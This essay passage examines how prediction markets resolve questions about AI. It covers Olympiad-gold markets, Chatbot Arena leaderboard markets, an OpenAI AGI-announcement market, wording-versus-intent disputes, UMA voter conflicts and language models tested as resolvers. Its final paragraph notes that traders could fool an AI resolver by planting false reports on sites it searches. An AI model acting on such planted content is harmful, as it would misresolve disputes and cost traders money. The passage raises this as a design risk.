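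The pricing formula shows how much the criteria would have to matter to explain the whole gap. Suppose that everyone agreed on a 70% chance of gold and that Manifold's market would count any gold. If the real-money markets could not wrongly resolve Yes, a price of 30% implies that their traders put the chance of a gold counting at 0.30/0.70, or 43%. That estimate was too high if the market in question was Polymarket's, where No ended up at 99.9 cents after two companies had reached the gold threshold.

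The criteria may not explain all of the difference, though. People who bet play money on a site popular with AI enthusiasts may have been more optimistic. Nobody could profit directly from the difference by trading on both sites, because mana doesn't convert into cash. A Polymarket bet could also tie up money until December, which discourages people from correcting a price they think is wrong.

Traders on both sites could also have been wrong about the contest. The Yudkowsky–Christiano market reached 85% in early 2025 but was down to 45% just before the event. In between, leading language models scored under 5% on the qualifying contest for the US team.

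### The 2026 market

Polymarket reused both sources for its 2026 market, where a Yes share cost about 82 cents in June, a month before the Olympiad. In July, two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had scored full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu called its score the first perfect one by a language model under the IMO's official judging process, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

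By August, the chance of Yes on a copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* had fallen by about 60 percentage points, to between 15% and 22%, even though AI had done better than the headline required.

If the market could not wrongly resolve to Yes, the June price implied at least an 82% chance that a gold would count, because the price can't exceed that chance. After the perfect scores, gold was no longer in doubt, so the August price implied about a 15% to 22% chance that it would count. Traders had apparently looked at the sources again, or given up hope that the AIMO Prize would lead to a Yes. The prices are only rough evidence because the market was tiny, with about $10,000 traded by August. It was due to close on December 31, 2026.

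Polymarket could have avoided the problem by naming the IMO's graders and the companies' published results as sources. It opened the new market in November 2025, after seeing how that year's market went.

### "Best AI model" markets

Markets on AI leaderboards settle from a source that is updated regularly and is easy to check. Many of Polymarket's leaderboard markets rely on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site scores and ranks the models based on these votes.

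Polymarket's *Best AI model on June 20?* gives the procedure in detail:

1. At noon Eastern time on the chosen date, the resolver looks at the overall text leaderboard with style control off.
2. The model with the highest rank wins.
3. If models share a rank, the one with the higher Arena score wins, using unrounded figures if necessary.
4. If the scores are also equal, the model whose name comes first alphabetically wins.

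A model that Polymarket didn't list when the market opened counts as "Other". If the leaderboard is offline, the market isn't resolved until the leaderboard comes back.

Style control is a statistical adjustment for the fact that voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. In a simplified version with one measure of style, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(s_A − s_B) + w(x_A − x_B)])

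Here s is a model's strength after the adjustment, x measures a feature such as answer length, and w is how much voters care about that feature. With style control off, the calculation leaves out the second term, so any advantage from style becomes part of the model's score.

For instance, suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A's longer answers make the style term 0.4. Voters will choose A about 60% of the time. A will then lead by roughly 70 points on the Arena's scale, which works like chess ratings, if style control is off, but the two models will have the same score if it is on. The winner of a "best AI model" market can therefore depend on a setting that isn't in the headline.

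The Arena has traditionally given models the same rank when it doesn't have enough votes to say confidently which is better. Polymarket's rules break these ties by comparing scores, so a difference that may be noise can decide who gets paid. The tiebreak makes sense for a market, which needs a single winner, but it doesn't show that the winning model is better.

These markets forecast which listed model the Arena's voters will favour on a given day. They don't measure how well models prove theorems or complete long software projects, except where voters test those skills. Unreleased models can't win unless their developers submit them. OpenAI's Olympiad model was among the best in the world at competition mathematics in July 2025, but it wouldn't have affected these markets if OpenAI kept it off the leaderboard.

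The narrow criteria make disputes less likely, because two people who read the same table at noon should agree on the answer. Traders seem comfortable with these criteria. In June 2026, Polymarket's market on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month had drawn about $1.85 million, nearly twice the volume of the 2025 Olympiad market.

### Markets on announcing AGI

A company's announcement can also settle a question. One Polymarket market resolves Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announces by December 31, 2026 that the company has created AGI. Official information from OpenAI is the main source, though a consensus of credible reporting also counts. Yes shares traded at about 12 to 13 cents in June 2026.

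The rules don't define AGI, and don't need to, because the market is about what OpenAI will say. It would resolve Yes if the company announced AGI and most experts disagreed, and No if the company built AGI but kept quiet or called it something else. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI also accepts a statement from developers, but only about a system that can pass four specified tests.

The pricing formula applies here too, with p as the chance that OpenAI creates AGI by the deadline, a as the chance that it announces AGI if it has created it, and b as the chance that it announces AGI if it hasn't. A price of 12.5% would fit a trader who thinks AGI is unlikely but expects OpenAI to announce it if it arrives, and sees a small chance of a false announcement if it doesn't (p = 0.1, a = 0.8, b = 0.05). The same price would also fit a trader who puts the chance of AGI at 50% but expects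 OpenAI to be cautious about announcing it (p = 0.5, a = 0.25, b = 0).

The rules are less clear about what counts as an announcement. A formal statement on OpenAI's website that it had created AGI would be easy to judge. If the chief executive told an interviewer that the company had "basically" built AGI, the resolver would have to decide whether this was an official announcement or loose talk. A researcher's post on social media would raise the same problem, since the rules don't define who is an official representative. Traders therefore have to predict what OpenAI will build, how executives will talk about AGI, and how UMA's voters will interpret their words.

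## Following the wording or the intent: the arguments and the remedies

A resolver deciding whether an interview remark counts as an official announcement of AGI can consult the wording of the rules or the purpose of the question. The two usually lead to the same answer, but when they conflict, either ruling will go against someone who forecast sensibly.

### The case for intent

In *Systematizing Epistemics*, researcher and forecaster David Manheim borrows a distinction from accounting. American accounting standards use detailed rules meant to cover every case, while international standards rely more on general principles such as good faith and full disclosure. Detailed rules make decisions predictable and suit situations where nobody trusts the person who will decide later. But they are fragile, because every unforeseen event or new trick requires another rule.

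Manheim thinks forecasting sites have put most of their effort into rules. This suits forecasters, who want no ambiguity, but readers and sponsors want an answer to the question they had in mind. In his example, a question meant to predict how many people would catch COVID-19 in the first half of 2020 could end up predicting how fast countries rolled out tests. He proposes that writers state a question's purpose so that resolvers can fall back on it when the wording is unclear.

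A commenter suggested that Manheim was in practice asking only that a question's intent override its wording whenever the two conflict. Manheim agreed in general but thought this was not specific enough. He argued more narrowly that intent should decide between readings when the wording is ambiguous, but should not change the answer when the wording is clear. The commenter replied that people disagree about which wordings are clear, and doubted that a flexible approach could work beyond a small group of like-minded forecasters.

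One of Manheim's own examples supports the commenter. Suppose the criteria name source X, which stops updating, leaves an old figure on its page and refers readers to source Y. The criteria clearly require X, but Manheim would use Y because the forecasters were trying to predict events in the world, not what a website would show.

Resolvers also have to know what the question's creator intended. This is easy for a question about COVID-19 cases but much harder for one about AI winning Olympiad gold, where each market's creator had a different achievement in mind.

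### The case for wording

The main argument for following the wording is that traders should know in advance what they are buying. Manheim's commenter thought Polymarket had changed the criteria of a US election market partway through, and trusted it much less afterwards.

Polymarket's market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election shows how traders can lose money when rules are ambiguous. According to *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a LessWrong post, the rules named official Venezuelan information as the primary source but added that a consensus of credible reporting would "also suffice". The government declared that Nicolás Maduro had won, while the opposition published more credible figures showing a win for its candidate, Edmundo González. In the post's view, the wording favoured Maduro. His shares traded at 75% on August 2 and 57% on August 5, but on August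 6 the market, with $6.15 million bet on it, resolved to González.

That was probably the right answer for a reader who wanted to know which candidate got more votes. But anyone who relied on the word "primary" lost their stake. Metaculus resolved its own question to Maduro, so two sites gave opposite answers about the same election. A Manifold market avoided the dispute because its question was whom the electoral council would declare the winner.

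Supporters of strict wording also say that discretion invites bias. Strict wording has a similar weakness, because whoever controls the source can influence the outcome. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an example in *Mantic Monday* (January 2026). A Polymarket market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the market resolved, the map changed to falsely show the town as captured. The market resolved Yes, and the Russian advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the edit unapproved and fired a staff member.

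Commenters on the Venezuela post disagreed about how harmful such surprises are. One argued that traders could price in a 5% risk of a strange ruling. The post's writer compared this to a security with a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. If the security's price fell, investors would not know whether the company was in trouble or the executive was losing hair. Disputes are also most likely over controversial events, where a trusted answer would be most useful.

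The risk may be higher for AI questions. Another commenter guessed that a third of AI questions on Metaculus and two-thirds on Manifold were ambiguous enough to shift a forecast by more than 10%. Many questions about benchmarks, for example, don't say whether a model may search the web or submit the most common answer from several attempts. The commenter also thought the share of ambiguous questions would be easy to halve.

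### Why more detail can make a question worse

Adding detail to the criteria leaves fewer gaps, but each new condition can make the ruling differ from what the headline question suggests. A commenter on an earlier LessWrong post about ambiguity gave the example of a market on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, about whether student loan debt would be forgiven. The rules carefully defined broad-based relief but required it to come through a law or an executive order. In August 2022 the Biden administration announced a large forgiveness plan that used neither, and traders who had missed the requirement lost money. Kalshi later edited the page to highlight the requirement.

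The commenter thought the market had failed because the relief had clearly happened. In hindsight that is less clear, since courts blocked the plan that autumn before it cancelled any debt. The headline was ambiguous, because "forgiven" could mean that the government had announced relief or that borrowers had received it.

Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes this as a trade-off between ambiguity and "misalignment", his term for a gap between a question's wording and its intent. In one of his examples, a market on a North Korean missile launch required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm the details for security reasons, so the market resolved No. Gil points out that if forecasters notice such a gap, they forecast how the wording will be applied, and the reader learns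 less about the event. If they don't notice it, the reader gets a useful forecast but the forecasters lose.

Even if each condition in a question is unlikely to contradict the ordinary meaning of the headline, the chance that at least one does grows with the number of conditions. With ten conditions and an independent 2% chance for each, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

Looser wording can therefore make a question more relevant. In the discussion of his post, Manheim compared two questions about a US gun bill. One was whether Democrats would pass the bill, identified by its number, with 51 Senate votes. That is easy to check but would miss the same measure passing as part of another bill. The other was whether Congress would enact "a bill such as" this one. He preferred the second, though he accepted that it would be harder to resolve.

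Traders call someone who loses an otherwise far-sighted bet on a technicality a "rulescuck". Alexander collected recent cases in which traders felt this had happened to them:

- In January 2026 US forces bombed Venezuela and captured Maduro. Polymarket's invasion market resolved No because its rules required an intention to control territory.
- Kalshi settled a market on the 2025 Oscars audience using the first figure in the *New York Times*, although the paper published a higher one the next day.

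Alexander thinks nearly all the cases he discusses come from honest ambiguity. Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand, so he expects a few to go wrong no matter how long the rules are.

### Who votes on Polymarket's disputes

Since no wording covers every case, it matters who decides the rest. On Polymarket, holders of UMA tokens decide by vote, and several news organisations examined them in 2026. Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, describe a Canadian who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree a cease-fire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and he learned that mostly anonymous token holders would decide whether it counted.

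According to Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, a Wall Street Journal investigation found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, found conflicts more often. Voters had live bets on 36 of 50 randomly chosen markets that went to a UMA vote, and in every case they voted for the side they had bet on. The two investigations may have matched wallets to accounts differently.

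Voting in line with a bet doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who believes the answer is Yes will buy Yes shares and vote Yes. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. Polymarket said only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the past year, and that the penalty for voting incorrectly discourages people from voting for their own bets.

But the penalty is only 0.1% of a voter's stake, so someone with $500,000 in tokens risks about $500. If that person also holds 100,000 Yes shares, raising the chance of a Yes ruling by one percentage point is worth $1,000 on average. Alexander offers the better defence that token holders want people to keep trusting UMA because their tokens would otherwise lose value. But by May 2026, all UMA tokens together were worth only about $46 million, so holders had less value to protect.

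One voter, known as Scout, defended voting on markets he had bet on, telling the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". People with money at stake do have the strongest reason to study the rules. Courts deal with the same problem by letting interested parties argue the case but not decide it. A lawsuit reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) alleges that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

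### Clarifications and replacement questions

A clarification can fix a gap in a question's wording before anyone trades on it, but a late one may decide who gets paid. In March 2026, Polymarket had a $12 million market on whether President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would talk that month. A reporter asked Trump during the month whether he had spoken to Xi about the Iran war, and Trump said he had. The price of Yes rose to 96.5% after a holder of roughly 10% of the votes announced support for Yes. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved No.

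Polymarket's influence has limits. In March 2025 UMA's voters were leaning towards Yes on whether Ukraine had agreed to a US minerals deal. According to Alexander, a Polymarket employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to Yes. Alexander regards this as the only real breakdown among his cases. In another case, Polymarket refunded traders because it believed UMA's ruling was wrong.

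UMA's voters also ruled No in the market on Strategy's bitcoin sale, after Polymarket issued a clarification about late confirmation. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes a trader who said he had lost $500,000. He argued that Polymarket had changed the rules and left the voters no choice but to ratify the change.

Gil suggests a fairer way to make a substantial change. The platform would close the old question to new forecasts, score it under the original criteria and open a better-worded replacement. Metaculus could have done this when it dropped the limit on training data from its question on weakly general AI. The drawback is a break in a forecast that people have followed for years.

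Question writers can also state in advance whether the wording or the intent takes priority. A LessWrong commenter proposed listing the question, the method of resolving it and a note on how the two relate. For a question about COVID-19 cases, the writer might note that the figure on a named website on a certain day counts unconditionally, or that the website is only a guide and the writer's intent overrides it. Traders would then know which rule applies before they buy, although under the second they would still have to predict the writer's judgment. Such a note would be easy to add, and it would have helped in the Venezuelan case.

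### Annulment and partial resolution

Annulment avoids rewarding one side for guessing how a resolver would read a gap in the criteria. In 2022, Manifold users bet on how much of Petrov Day, an annual LessWrong event, would pass before someone used a "big red button" to take down the site's front page. A bug let an unauthorised user press it within hours. The site's administrators restored the page, and the market's creator first decided the press did not count, then resolved the market N/A.

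Annulment also wastes forecasters' work, and it can hurt people who trade on several sites. Suppose Yes costs 70 cents on one site and No costs 20 cents on another. Buying both costs 90 cents and pays $1 if both sites resolve the question the same way, whether Yes or No. If the first site annuls its market and refunds the 70 cents, and the second resolves Yes, the trader loses 20 cents instead of making 10.

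Augur, another prediction market, let people bet that a question would turn out to be invalid. Traders could use these bets as insurance, and others could take a high price as a sign that the question was poorly worded. On an older version of the site, however, scammers made money by writing invalid questions on purpose.

Partial resolution splits the payout between Yes and No. The creator of a Manifold market on whether Russia would use chemical weapons said that the market might resolve at 33% if there was a two-thirds chance that someone else had staged the attack. A Yes share would then pay a third of its full value. Partial resolution reflects uncertainty about the facts better than a forced Yes or No, but it makes the price depend partly on what percentage traders expect the creator to choose.

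### Panels and families of questions

An expert panel, such as Metaculus's Resolution Council, can consider evidence that no single source reports, and it can follow a question's intent if forecasters trust it. Gil warns that forecasters then have to predict the panel's decision, which many find less interesting than predicting the world, and that some may fear corruption. Even an arbiter willing to follow the intent may struggle to interpret a question. In 2016, two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell lab-grown meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. They eventually needed an arbiter to decide what the terms meant, and the arbiter was unsure of the ruling even after making it.

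A panel's decisions could be more predictable if it ruled on hypothetical cases early. For the weakly general AI question, it could say now whether a model that has read walkthroughs can still be said to "learn" *Montezuma's Revenge*. Published rulings would also serve as precedents for later questions.

Another approach is to ask several precise questions about one vague idea. Gil cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, which asked forecasters about several measurable signs of the trends it cared about. No single set of criteria then has to represent the whole idea, and differences between the forecasts show how much the definitions matter. However, forecasters have limited time, so each question may attract fewer of them. Readers also have to look at more than one number, which is less convenient than a single date for AGI.

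### Language models as resolvers

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether language models could settle disputes in place of UMA's voters. Of 140,582 Polymarket events collected in October 2025, 558 had a dispute, and 259 of those had resolved. Five models searched the web and ruled on each of the 259 three times, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final outcome 89.58% of the time, just ahead of Qwen Max at 89.19%. Qwen Max was more consistent, giving the same answer all three times in 96% of cases.

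The agreement rate probably overstates how well the models did. The researchers told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a prompt can't guarantee that a model ignores a later report of the result. The sample also appears to include markets that settled after one dispute, without a token vote, and these were probably easier. The researchers did not compare the models with a simple rule such as always answering No. Most importantly, agreeing with UMA doesn't show that a model is right, which matters especially if the worry is that UMA's voters are biased.

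The models did much worse at predicting which events would be disputed. Given only the rules and dates of 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified 57% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified only about a third of the disputed events. The researchers concluded that disputes come mainly from messy events and conflicting reports, not from the wording. But a vague term causes a dispute only if a borderline case occurs, so the models' poor predictions don't show that the wording is harmless.

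Alexander is interested in using language models earlier, to write pages of rules covering every edge case they can find. The extra rules might catch more gaps, but some could contradict the headline, and few traders would read them all.

According to *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026), Polymarket was testing a rebuilt system with "modular oracles" in October 2026. If a platform appointed a language model as resolver, it could publish the model and the prompt so that traders could try hypothetical cases before betting. Traders could also look for ways to fool the model, such as planting false reports on websites it was likely to search.
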